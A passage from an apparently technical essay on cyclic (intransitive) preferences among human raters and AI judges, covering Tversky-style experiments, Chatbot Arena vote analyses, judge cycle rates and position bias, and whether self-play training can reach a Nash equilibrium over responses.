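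Preferences over responses could form a cycle if readers miss small differences in accuracy. Suppose each of five replies is slightly longer and slightly more accurate than the one before. Such a reader would pick the shorter reply from each neighbouring pair, but would prefer the longest reply to the shortest because the difference in accuracy is then large enough to notice.

Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight whose first choices fitted the pattern. Each of the eight then judged all ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. Tversky reported a significant majority cycle in five of the eight, counting each person's repeated choices as votes. His test was faulty, and a correction published in 1985 left only one significant case. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, count three using more accurate methods.

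Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, raise the deeper objection that one person's choices can form a majority cycle over time even if she has a consistent ranking every day. They imagine a professor whose student offers her two meeting places at a time, and she always picks the one nearer to where she has been teaching. On Mondays she ranks the places A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over a term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. The pattern is the same as in the car panel, with three days in place of three groups.

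They therefore ask whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Suppose someone chooses x over y 90 percent of the time and y over z 90 percent of the time. If each choice reflects a consistent ranking, both preferences must hold together at least 80 percent of the time, and whenever they do, the person also prefers x to z. The person should therefore choose x over z at least 80 percent of the time. In general,

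P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The same inequality applies to a crowd of people who each have a consistent ranking, so the three majorities in a cycle of three can't add up to more than 200 percent, and they can't all be larger than two thirds. The car panel is therefore the strongest evenly balanced cycle that such a crowd can produce. If researchers found a cycle of three responses in which every majority was 80 percent, at least some of the judges would have to be inconsistent.

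In Tversky's data, six of the eight students broke the inequality, but Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one did so by more than chance could explain. They then ran their own version with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the inequality significantly, both from the same student, compared with about three expected by chance alone. In simulations, their test detected 77 percent of the randomly generated patterns that broke the inequality, so it probably didn't miss many large violations.

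Ranyard and colleagues disagree that people are almost always consistent. They reanalysed usable data on 90 people from Tversky's experiment and four replications. For 41 of them, the best-supported model was one in which the person's majority choices cycle. Tversky's pattern was also too predictable to be noise. Of the 29 participants whose choices fitted it in a separate test, 20 showed it again, compared with 5 of the 31 others.

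The two groups of researchers disagree less than it seems. For 15 of the 41 people, including all four from Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, the best-supported model has a majority cycle but satisfies the inequality. Like the professor, these people could have had a consistent ranking at every moment. That matters for whether they are rational, but not for a reward model. If a developer pooled the professor's choices without recording the day, no set of scores could reproduce the resulting table.

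These experiments don't show how often ordinary choices cycle. Tversky designed the gambles to produce cycles, and two of the five studies screened people for the pattern first. Even so, about half of the 90 people chose consistently.

Elections are more like a crowd of judges, and List, whose work on large electorates came up earlier, thinks cycles seem rare in real votes. But an election usually has a few candidates, while a language model can produce thousands of responses to one prompt, so there are far more ways for a cycle to form.

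### The cyclic share in Chatbot Arena votes

On Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer or call a tie. Wenqian Xing's *Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses 57,477 of these comparisons to test whether one score per model can explain the votes. Dropping ties, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, leaves 15,001 votes across 32 models and 74 of their 496 possible pairs.

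The test splits the log-odds into a ranking component and a cyclic component, as in the earlier examples, but gives more weight to pairs with more votes. Xing finds that the cyclic component accounts for 4.2 percent of the sum of the squared log-odds, using the same weights.

For comparison, here is the same share for three examples from earlier and for a person who makes the choices 90, 90 and 70 percent of the time:

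| Example | A over B | B over C | A over C | Cyclic share | Majority cycle? | Possible with consistent rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car panel | 67% | 67% | 33% | 100% | yes | yes |
| 60 percent example | 60% | 60% | 60% | 11% | no | yes |
| Lopsided example | 55% | 95% | 55% | 33% | no | yes |
| 90–90–70 example | 90% | 90% | 70% | 40% | no | no |

The cyclic share can be large even when there is no majority cycle. The 4.2 percent for Chatbot Arena is well below every share in the table, but the comparison is rough because the site's models range from weak to strong, and large differences in strength make the cyclic share smaller. The share could be higher among a few closely matched models.

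Some of the 4.2 percent is also noise. Scores for 32 models have only 31 independent differences, while the votes give 74 log-odds, so random variation almost always leaves something the scores can't fit. Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, then used them to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes with the same number per pair. Bradley–Terry was exactly right in these simulations, but the cyclic share still averaged 2.5 percent. It exceeded 3.5 percent only one time in twenty and rarely reached 4.2 percent (p = 0.008). The real votes therefore contain a cyclic component, but noise alone would produce more than half of the measured share.

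The result holds if the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200 instead of 100, but it is somewhat sensitive to how ties count. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, the p-value rises to 0.06, and adding pairs with fewer votes then makes the result clearly insignificant.

Predicting these votes from one score per model loses very little accuracy. Xing estimates the loss at 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. For comparison, the result of a fair coin toss contains one bit.

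The test also doesn't identify any majority cycle. Xing examined the triples of models one by one, and the largest departure from Bradley–Terry was about three standard errors, which is unremarkable among so many triples. Even a clear departure need not involve a majority cycle, as the 60 percent example shows. The votes are pooled across many prompts, so models can form a cycle even if the responses to each prompt don't.

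A more direct approach would be to estimate the probability that the majorities are consistent with a single ranking. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) present a method for this in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, which also measures the cyclic component separately. They apply it to dominance contests among animals.

### Uneven attention

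Xing proposes that a cyclic component can appear even when the responses have true values that everyone would agree on after careful thought. Judges have limited time, and some differences are easier to notice than others. In the simplest version of this account, the log-odds of choosing one response over another are

attention × difference in true value.

Bradley–Terry still fits if attention is the same for every pair, because attention then only rescales the scores. If attention varies from pair to pair, the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C generally no longer sum to the log-odds of preferring A to C.

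Xing's example has three responses with true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose B and C have the same layout, so readers see at once that C leaves out a step, while A's layout is so different that readers find it hard to compare with either. Attention might then be 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. Multiplying attention by the difference in true value gives log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2, so 60 percent choose A over B, 60 percent choose A over C, and 88 percent choose B over C.

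The majority picks the better response in all three pairs. But B wins 64 percent of its comparisons on average and A only 60 percent, so Bradley–Terry gives B the highest score. The same reversal occurred in the lopsided example, where one could defend B as the winner of a Borda count. That defence fails here because A is the best response, and B scores highest only because its advantage over C is easy to see.

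Nash learning would choose A in this case, because A is a Condorcet winner. But it wouldn't help against a shared bias, such as the preference for familiar formats mentioned earlier. Xing's full account covers such biases with a second term for habits and first impressions.

This account is hard to test with votes alone. Xing proves that if attention and habits can vary freely from pair to pair, any set of true values can explain any set of votes. An even split could mean that two responses are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference.

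How long people take to decide could help separate these cases. Xing uses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Some people were up to six times as sensitive to the differences as others. If people like these judged different pairs of responses, their votes would contain a cyclic component even though they all agreed on what counted as better. But judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, and the experiment doesn't show that attention caused the cyclic component in the Arena votes.

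Careless voting is an even simpler explanation. If 90 percent of people prefer A to B and 90 percent prefer B to C, Bradley–Terry requires 98.8 percent to prefer A to C. Suppose those are the true shares, but a fifth of the voters click at random. The recorded shares fall to 82, 82 and 89 percent, and the log-odds around the triple add up to 0.94 instead of zero. That is more than twice the total for the 60 percent example, though nobody's preferences have changed. The effect is much smaller when the majorities are closer to even. With true shares of 67, 67 and 80 percent, the total is only about 0.05.

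### Votes between related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, find a more specific pattern in a much larger set of Arena votes. They use 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Without looking at the votes, they sorted the pairs of models into four kinds: versions of the same model, different sizes from the same generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then fitted

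log-odds = k × (difference in scores),

with k set to 1 for unrelated models and a separate k for each of the other kinds. If Bradley–Terry were right, every k would be 1. They repeated the analysis on a smaller set of votes from 2025, with these results:

| Kind of pair | k, 2023–24 votes | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Different sizes, same generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
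| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.17 |

People therefore favor the stronger of two related models more often than the scores predict. For example, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against the smaller one, but the two models' results against other opponents imply 60.3 percent. The 2025 results are less certain. They can't rule out a k of 1 for every kind of pair taken separately, but they are significant when taken together.

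These multipliers violate Bradley–Terry without creating a majority cycle. Suppose a new version of a model has a score of 1.0, the old version has 0.5 and an unrelated model has 0.2. Without the multiplier, the log-odds are 0.5 for new over old, 0.3 for old over unrelated and 0.8 for new over unrelated, so the first two add up to the third. A multiplier of 1.37 raises the log-odds for new over old to 0.685, and the sum around the triple becomes 0.685 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.185. In general, the sum is (k − 1) times the difference between the two related models' scores, so the cyclic component is nonzero whenever k isn't 1 and the scores differ. But multiplying log-odds by a positive number can't change which model has the majority. In this example, the new version's share of the vote against the old one rises from 62 to 66 percent, and the ranking stays the same.

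People judge similar models more decisively. Bakshi and colleagues suggest this is because near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a vote between them depends on the few things that differ, while a choice between two very different answers is more a matter of taste. Voters called a tie in 44 percent of comparisons between versions of the same model, compared with 35 percent for unrelated models. But when they did see a difference between near-copies, they tended to agree on which was better.

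The researchers see this as evidence against the attention account, which they think predicts less decisive votes when two models are hard to tell apart. That conclusion may be premature, because Xing's formula allows attention to be high for similar answers, as in the example where B and C had the same layout. But the result counts against the simpler idea that people overlook small differences.

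Allowing for related models barely changed the rankings. No model moved by more than 8 Elo points or three places on the 2023–24 leaderboard, and no two related models swapped places. About 89 percent of the votes were between unrelated models, so those votes largely determined the scores. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new model beats its old one, because the usual scores put that rate too close to 50 percent.

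Bakshi and colleagues also tried statistical models that can represent cycles by giving each language model several numbers instead of one. When trained on some of the votes and tested on the rest, these statistical models improved prediction by at most about 0.02 percent, and they did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs of language models they hadn't seen. If strong majority cycles were common among the language models on the site, the statistical models should have done better, so this is the best evidence so far that such cycles aren't common. Cycles among responses to individual prompts could still be common, because they could cancel out when the votes are pooled.

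### Several responses to one prompt

A reward model scores responses to a given prompt, so the most relevant evidence would come from many people comparing the same three or more responses to one prompt. None of the studies in this section has such data. On Chatbot Arena, each prompt gets only one vote, so there is no majority to measure for any single prompt. The evidence is therefore too thin to estimate how common cycles in human preferences are within a prompt.

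There is some indirect evidence of a cyclic component. For pairs of summaries written by the same model, Bakshi and colleagues estimate a k of 1.17 from an older set of human judgments. Two samples from one model are often near-copies, and developers commonly use such pairs to train reward models. But the effect wasn't clear in the training portion of the data alone, and the researchers only hypothesize that reward models have the same problem as the leaderboard.

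The PRISM dataset comes closer, because its 1,396 participants rated between two and four answers on one screen. But ratings are numbers, so one person's ratings always rank the answers, possibly with ties. They can't form a cycle, even if the same person's choices would have formed one when the answers were shown two at a time.

The PRISM dataset shows how unreliable individual judgments can be. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had rated nearly identical prompts and responses. In 136 of those pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

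The median person was inconsistent on 56 percent of their pairs, compared with 20 percent for all pairs together. Both figures can be right only if the people who contributed the most pairs were much more consistent than the rest. Neither figure measures cycles, because a person can change a rating without preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Inconsistency does make cycles harder to study, because careless answers can look like cyclic preferences. Suppose someone firmly ranks A over B over C but gives the wrong answer to each comparison with probability e. Their three answers form a cycle in two cases:

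1. They get only A against C wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)².
2. They get A against B and B against C wrong but A against C right, which has probability e²(1 − e).

The total is e(1 − e), so a person who slips 10 percent of the time will appear to have a cycle 9 percent of the time, and one who slips 20 percent of the time will do so 16 percent of the time. A cycle rate from single answers means little unless researchers also repeat the questions to measure how often people slip.

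Another drawback of counting cycles is that a single reversed comparison can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a perfect ranking of 102 items with one comparison reversed. The reversal creates one cycle of three if the two items are two places apart in the ranking, and 100 if they are the first and the last. In their own experiment, the two sets of choices that significantly broke the inequality contained 29 and 46 cycles of three, but 12 sets that didn't break it significantly contained more than 29.

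Asking more people helps identify the real majority cycles if everyone is equally likely to make a mistake on every comparison and is right more often than not. In a large enough panel, mistakes would narrow each majority but not reverse it, so the panel would find the same cycles as one that made no mistakes.

Real raters' inconsistencies don't always balance out. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. The less consistent half of the raters rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Errors that lean in one direction could create or hide a majority cycle, and a larger panel wouldn't average out those errors.

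*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between answers to 300,000 questions, but most of them can't show whether human preferences cycle. These come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the label depends on the scores that readers' votes gave each comment. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, the dataset records that people preferred the later one. Every such preference is for the higher-scored comment, so these preferences can never form a cycle, whatever readers would have chosen in direct comparisons. The paper reports how often choices form cycles only for AI judges.

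## How often AI judges' preferences cycle

AI judges need separate study because developers often use one to pick the better response when collecting training comparisons and another to decide which trained model is better. For example, in *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on verdicts from Qwen3-32B and then had GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the results. Cycles in the judges' preferences can distort both the training and the evidence about which training method works best, even if people's preferences don't cycle.

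Published rates for AI judges run from under 1 percent to 68 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count.

### What a coin toss would give

A judge who tosses a fair coin for every pair provides a baseline. Three responses form three pairs, so there are eight equally likely patterns of verdicts. Two of them are cycles, one in each direction, so 25 percent of sets of three have a cycle. Larger sets give a cycle more chances to appear, so the rate rises to 62.5 percent for sets of four and 88 percent for sets of five. Five responses form ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, and only 120 of those (one for each possible ranking) have no cycle.

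Here are the main published rates beside what a coin toss would give on the same count:

| Study | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Triples that form a cycle | 0.25–2.9% | 25% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Sets of four with at least one cycle | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sets of four with at least one cycle | 8.2% | 62.5% |
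| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Testable triples that form a cycle | 4.7% | 33–50% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | Testable triples that form a cycle | 12.2% | 33–50% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | Testable triples that form a cycle | 15.3% | 33–50% |
| *ELSPR* | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses, out of seven per question, in a cyclic cluster | 68% | 96% |

Every judge produced fewer cycles than coin flips would, most of them by a wide margin. *Voting with the Graph* first appeared in October 2025, and its figures here come from a later revision that covers newer judges. It found cycles in 5 to 9 percent of sets of four responses, depending on the judge. If there are no ties, a set with a cycle has one or two cyclic triples out of four, so GPT-5.2's rate of 5.0 percent means that 1.25 to 2.5 percent of triples were cyclic. Xu and colleagues found about the same rate for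 GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023.

Jahan and colleagues' rates are harder to interpret. The researchers exclude triples in which one response wins the first two comparisons. The third comparison can't complete a cycle in those triples, so excluding them raises the rate for any judge. A judge choosing at random would produce cycles in 33 percent of the remaining triples, or 50 percent if the researchers also exclude triples in which one response loses the first two comparisons. They don't report the number of triples, so the rates could be imprecise.

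The 68 percent in *ELSPR* looks alarming mainly because of how its method treats ties. The judge compares each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and a changed verdict counts as a tie. The method puts two responses in the same cluster if a chain of wins and ties leads from each to the other.

Suppose seven essays deserve the marks 1 through 7, and a judge can detect only gaps of two marks or more. It ranks every pair correctly except essays one mark apart, where it picks whichever appears first. A chain of ties then connects all seven essays, so the method puts them in one cluster and reports 100 percent. Yet there is no cycle like the car panel's, and a single score per essay explains every verdict.

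*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes a measure that is less easily inflated: the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For the seven essays, three of the 21 verdicts would have to change. If the judge instead ranked them correctly except for preferring the worst to the best, only one would have to change, although all seven would again share a cluster. The paper separately scores how often a judge contradicts itself on a single pair.

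### Order effects and near-ties

Xu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts that ranks models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. For each pair of answers, the judge gave the probability that one was better than the other. They showed the judge every pair twice in each order and averaged the four results.

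They measured inconsistency in two ways. The hard measure counts prompts on which the verdicts for three models contradict each other. For the soft measure, they used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the judge's probability for one pair from its probabilities for the other two, then measured how far the prediction was from the actual probability. The soft measure detects a cyclic component even when there is no cycle.

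Their headline hard rates, including the 4 and 8.5 percent given earlier for GPT-4-Turbo, treat any average between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie and count inconsistent ties as violations. If A beats B but both tie with C, that counts. There are 27 possible patterns of wins, losses and ties among three answers, and 14 of them break the rule, but only two of the 14 are actual cycles. Without the band for ties, the rates are much lower:

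| Three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | With inconsistent ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only | With inconsistent ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 0.25% | 4.0% | 1.1% | 21.4% |
| One well ahead of two close ones | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.25% | 22.5% |
| One well behind two close ones | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 22.9% |
| All close | 2.9% | 8.5% | 2.0% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo still formed the most cycles when the models were close, but the counts are small: the 0.25 percent is two prompts and the 2.9 percent is 23. A judge who picked win, tie or loss at random would break the rule 52 percent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates with ties are below chance, even though they are close to the 25 percent expected from a coin toss. When only cycles are counted, GPT-3.5-Turbo did about as well as GPT-4-Turbo.

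The reason is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). If a judge always picks the first answer and researchers ask once per pair in a random order, its verdicts are random and 25 percent of triples are cycles. If they ask in both orders and average the verdicts, every pair is a tie and there are no cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to this extreme. On more than 96 percent of prompts, swapping the order changed its verdict on at least one of the three pairs.

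GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent, but for the three closest models, its verdicts on all three pairs stayed the same after the swap on only 217 of the 805 prompts. Its preferences formed a cycle on one of those 217 prompts and on 22 of the other 588. On each of those 588, at least one pair's average combined two opposite verdicts, so a small difference in confidence could decide the winner.

Xu and colleagues correctly conclude that position bias isn't the only cause of inconsistency, since some remains when the verdicts are stable. For these three models, though, the evidence comes from a single prompt. The comparison may also overstate the effect of position bias, because prompts with stable verdicts probably have larger differences in quality.

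The same effect appears between whole models. The 20 models formed no cycles when the researchers averaged all the results across prompts. When they used only one of the four results for each comparison, picked at random, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B, so this cycle came from using less data.

### Rankings that depend on the opponent

A benchmark can be unreliable without any cycle between models. As judge, GPT-4-Turbo rated its own answers level with GPT-4o's and preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also prefer its own answers to Claude 3 Opus's 68 percent of the time, but it did so 72 percent of the time. The log-odds around the loop of three models sum to about 0.19, less than half the total for the 60 percent example.

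Small mismatches like this can reorder models that are close together. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only 20 percent of the models held the same place in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61 percent of places on average.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament in which every model plays every other. They compared the resulting ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena, using the Spearman correlation, which is 100 percent when two rankings are identical:

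| | Fixed baseline | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|
| Without a correction for answer length | 81.4% | 85.4% |
| With a correction for answer length | 95.0% | 96.4% |

Correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers helped far more than changing the tournament format. Part of the round-robin gain may also come from having more data, since 20 models make 190 pairs instead of 19. The researchers ranked the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results, so the tournament still produces one score per model, which works better here because it draws on more opponents.

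### Whether more capable judges cycle less

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier research found inconsistent preferences to be common among AI judges and worse in weaker ones. The figures above only partly support this. GPT-3.5-Turbo was much less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo on the soft measure, with values around twice as high, but it didn't form more cycles once the researchers averaged over both orders.

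The broadest test had models choose between questions rather than responses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models pairs of questions and had each model pick the one it would rather answer, then answer it. The 200 questions covered ten categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and each model made 900 choices. More capable models formed fewer cycles. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its cycle rate was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect downward line and 0 no relationship.

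Each model saw each pair only once, in a random order, so a model with a strong position bias would form cycles whatever it preferred. When Wang and colleagues removed the six most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, which chance could explain (p = 0.13). In a second experiment, where models chose between work tasks from different industries, the correlation without the biased models was −0.25 (p = 0.42).

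Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered result, arguing that preferences are incoherent whether the cause is position bias or something deeper. They're right for a benchmark that asks about each pair once. But a developer can remove most of the effect of position bias by asking in both orders, and it is much less certain that capable models would still cycle less after that. The models were also choosing which question to answer, not judging the quality of a response, so the result may not carry over to AI judges.

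An AI judge's agreement with people is a poor predictor of how often its preferences cycle. In Jahan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout and Gemini-2.5-flash all matched human choices 68 to 69 percent of the time, yet Gemini's cycle rate was more than three times GPT-4o's. The judges' cycle rates more closely matched their sensitivity to the order of the answers. Swapping the answers lowered Gemini's and Llama's accuracy by nearly two points each but barely changed GPT-4o's.

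The cycle rate also depends on the judge's instructions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested several judging prompts on Qwen3-32B. With a prompt that asked for strict comparison on five criteria and discouraged ties, the judge produced cycles in 6.7 percent of sets and was 85.7 percent accurate. With a prompt that called for a tie whenever there was any doubt, the cycle rate fell to 2.3 percent, but accuracy fell to 76.8 percent. A low cycle rate can therefore result simply from the judge calling ties on hard comparisons.

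### Cycles as errors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat cycles as random mistakes and try to remove them during training. For each prompt, the model writes several responses and the judge compares every pair. Their method puts the responses in an order that fits most of the verdicts and discards the verdicts that disagree with it. It then rewards each response by its wins minus its losses in the remaining verdicts.

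They trained Qwen3-14B this way and tested it on the benchmark Arena-Hard, repeating each method five times:

| Reward during training | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 |
| Share of comparisons won | 51.6 |
| Remove a random verdict from each cycle | 51.6 |
| Reverse a random verdict in each cycle | 51.0 |
| Fit one score per response, ignore the cyclic component | 52.5 |
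| Discard the verdicts that disagree with the best order | 52.9 |

Scores typically varied by about one point between runs of the same method. The new method probably beats the plain win share, but its lead over fitting one score per response is too small to be good evidence that it is better.

The poor result from reversing verdicts only weakly supports the conclusion the researchers draw from it, that cycles come from uncertainty. If one mistake has turned a consistent ranking into a cycle of three, reversing a verdict at random corrects the mistake only a third of the time and otherwise reverses a correct verdict.

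Random mistakes also can't be the judge's main problem. With the stricter prompt, Qwen3-32B was wrong in 14.3 percent of comparisons. If these mistakes were independent, the formula e(1 − e) from the discussion of human raters would give a cycle in about 12 percent of triples. Even allowing for ties, at least 19 percent of sets of four would then contain a cycle, nearly three times the 6.7 percent the researchers found. Most of the judge's mistakes therefore fit into a consistent ranking, as they would if it reliably preferred longer answers, so removing cycles doesn't correct them.

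*ELSPR* removes inconsistent verdicts from a judge's training data, much as Skywork's cleaning removed disputed labels. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts on answers from 14 models. Within each cyclic cluster, they ranked the answers by wins and dropped the verdicts that disagreed with that ranking, about a fifth of the data. They then trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on either the full or the cleaned data and tested it on answers from seven other models. The share of responses in cyclic clusters was 64.28 percent after training on the full data and 50.50 percent after training on the cleaned data. Dropping a random fifth of the data instead made little difference.

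The smaller judge became more consistent than its teacher model, so consistency can be trained without a more capable model. But the training raised its agreement with human choices only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

### Cycles as conflicting criteria

Cycles could instead show that a judge cares about several things at once. An appendix to *ELSPR* describes three answers, one the most rigorous, one the richest in content and one the most vivid, which can form a cycle as the developer's three programs did. The competing rankings that *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* attributes to a single judge could also produce cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues accept that such cycles can be legitimate and that their method would then discard real preferences.

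Xu and colleagues also suspect hidden criteria. They gave GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each prompt, which should reduce cycles if the judge had been switching between unstated criteria. For the three closest models, the number of cycles stayed at 23. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing made its verdicts more stable. They stayed the same on 301 prompts, up from 217, when the responses were swapped, but the number of cycles doubled to 47. The researchers suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria. However, only one of the 47 cycles came from prompts with stable verdicts, so most could still result from close calls.

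Repeating each comparison can help separate the two explanations. A judge with a consistent ranking who slips on 10 percent of verdicts will form a cycle among three responses 9 percent of the time. If researchers repeat each comparison five times and take the majority verdict, the rate falls to 0.8 percent. If the judge really does prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90 percent of the time, that cycle will appear 73 percent of the time with single verdicts and 97 percent of the time with majorities of five.

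Asking repeatedly works only if the slips vary from one attempt to the next. Jahan and colleagues asked three times, and Xu and colleagues asked twice in each order, but both used a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in the judge's output. A judge at that setting gives nearly the same answer every time, so an arbitrary choice between two equally good responses can look like a firm preference. Sampling at a higher temperature or rewording the instructions would be a better test.

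A cycle that survives swapping the order of the answers and repeating the comparison could still come from a fixed bias. A judge might prefer the longer of two answers whenever it can't detect a difference in accuracy, which would produce cycles like those in Tversky's experiment with gambles. To test whether conflicting criteria caused a cycle, researchers could ask the judge for separate verdicts on accuracy, length, tone and so on. If they did, each criterion would give a consistent ranking, and combining the criteria would reproduce the cycle. Even then, the criteria would be the judge's own, and people might weigh them differently. Human votes on Chatbot Arena have only a small cyclic component, so they give little reason to assume that people share a judge's cycles.

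## Whether one model can hold the equilibrium and training can reach it

Even if preferences over responses cycle and many prompts have no Condorcet winner, a developer would need a population of models only if a single model couldn't represent the equilibrium or training couldn't find it without one. A single model can easily represent the equilibrium, but finding it is harder, and one standard method uses a population of past copies of the same model.

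### One model can mix its answers

For a given prompt, the Nash equilibrium and a language model's output are both probability distributions over responses, so one model can be the equilibrium.

A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and the probability of each word depends on what it has written so far. In the car panel example, suppose the verdict begins with "Lease", the page of costs with "Here" and the question with "How". The model plays the equilibrium if it gives each of those words a probability of one third and then finishes whichever reply it has started. If two replies begin the same way, the model chooses between them at the first word where they differ. Any distribution over responses can be broken down into word-by-word probabilities like this. In practice, the network has to be big enough and well enough trained to get those probabilities right.

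A population of models can't do better than a single model that randomizes its responses. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that any random mixture of policies is equivalent to one policy that gives each response its average probability across the mixture. If a developer had three models, one that always gave A, one that always gave B and one that always gave C, and picked one at random for each reply, the judge would see the same distribution of responses as from a single model that chose among A, B and C with the same probabilities.

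*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that a preference game with more than two players still has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy, though it may also have equilibria in which the players' policies differ.

One model can hold the equilibrium, but only if the developer samples from it, and the mix is easy to lose after training. Many systems can run a model so that it always picks the likeliest next word. A model with shares of 34, 33 and 33 percent would then give A every time, and it would lose two to one to a rival that always gives C. Lowering the temperature has a milder effect of the same kind. At a temperature of 0.1, a mix of 40, 30 and 30 percent becomes about 90, 5 and 5. A company also loses the mix if it saves the first answer to a common question and reuses it.

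### Self-play on the car panel

Can training find the mix? The simplest idea is self-play. In each round, the trainer works out how often each response would beat the current policy, then raises the probability of the responses that win more:

new π(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(η × win rate of y against π).

The symbol ∝ means that the trainer rescales the results to add up to 1, and η is the step size. Swamy and colleagues derive this rule, called multiplicative weights, as the form their method takes for language models.

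Take the car panel and a policy that starts at 50 percent A, 25 percent B and 25 percent C. Against this policy, A wins 50 percent of the time, B 46 percent and C 54 percent. With a step size of 6, which is large enough to show the pattern quickly, one round moves the policy to 49, 19 and 32 percent. The next round gives 43, 16 and 42, and the one after that 32, 15 and 53. C is now well ahead, which makes B the best reply, and so on round. After round 0, the table shows the rounds in which the leading reply's share peaked:

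| Round | Current policy (A, B, C) | Average of all rounds so far (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| 4 | 21%, 18%, 61% | 39%, 19%, 42% |
| 9 | 14%, 76%, 10% | 25%, 36%, 39% |
| 14 | 87%, 7%, 7% | 37%, 36%, 27% |
| 20 | 5%, 2%, 93% | 38%, 26%, 36% |
| 28 | 1%, 97%, 2% | 28%, 34%, 38% |
| 37 | 98%, 1%, 1% | 35%, 36%, 29% |

The current policy keeps getting worse. By round 37, an opponent that always gives C beats it 66 percent of the time. The average policy, meanwhile, moves towards giving each response one third of the time, and no opponent beats the round-37 average more than about 51 percent of the time.

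The policy spirals outwards because each update lowers the product of the three shares. That product is largest when the shares are equal, which is the equilibrium, so a falling product means that the policy is moving away from it. With this step size, the update multiplies A's share by exp(b − c), B's by exp(c − a) and C's by exp(a − b), ignoring a common factor. Those three factors multiply to 1, so they don't change the product. But the new shares add up to slightly more than 1 unless the policy is already at the equilibrium, and rescaling them shrinks all three, which lowers the product.

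With infinitely small steps, the shrinking disappears and the policy goes round the same loop forever. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a more general result for a family of learning rules. If the equilibrium mixes all the options, then from almost every starting point the policy keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began. The paper also shows that the current policies can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it doesn't mix, which in a preference game means a Condorcet winner. Self-play is therefore much less risky for a developer whose prompts all have Condorcet winners.

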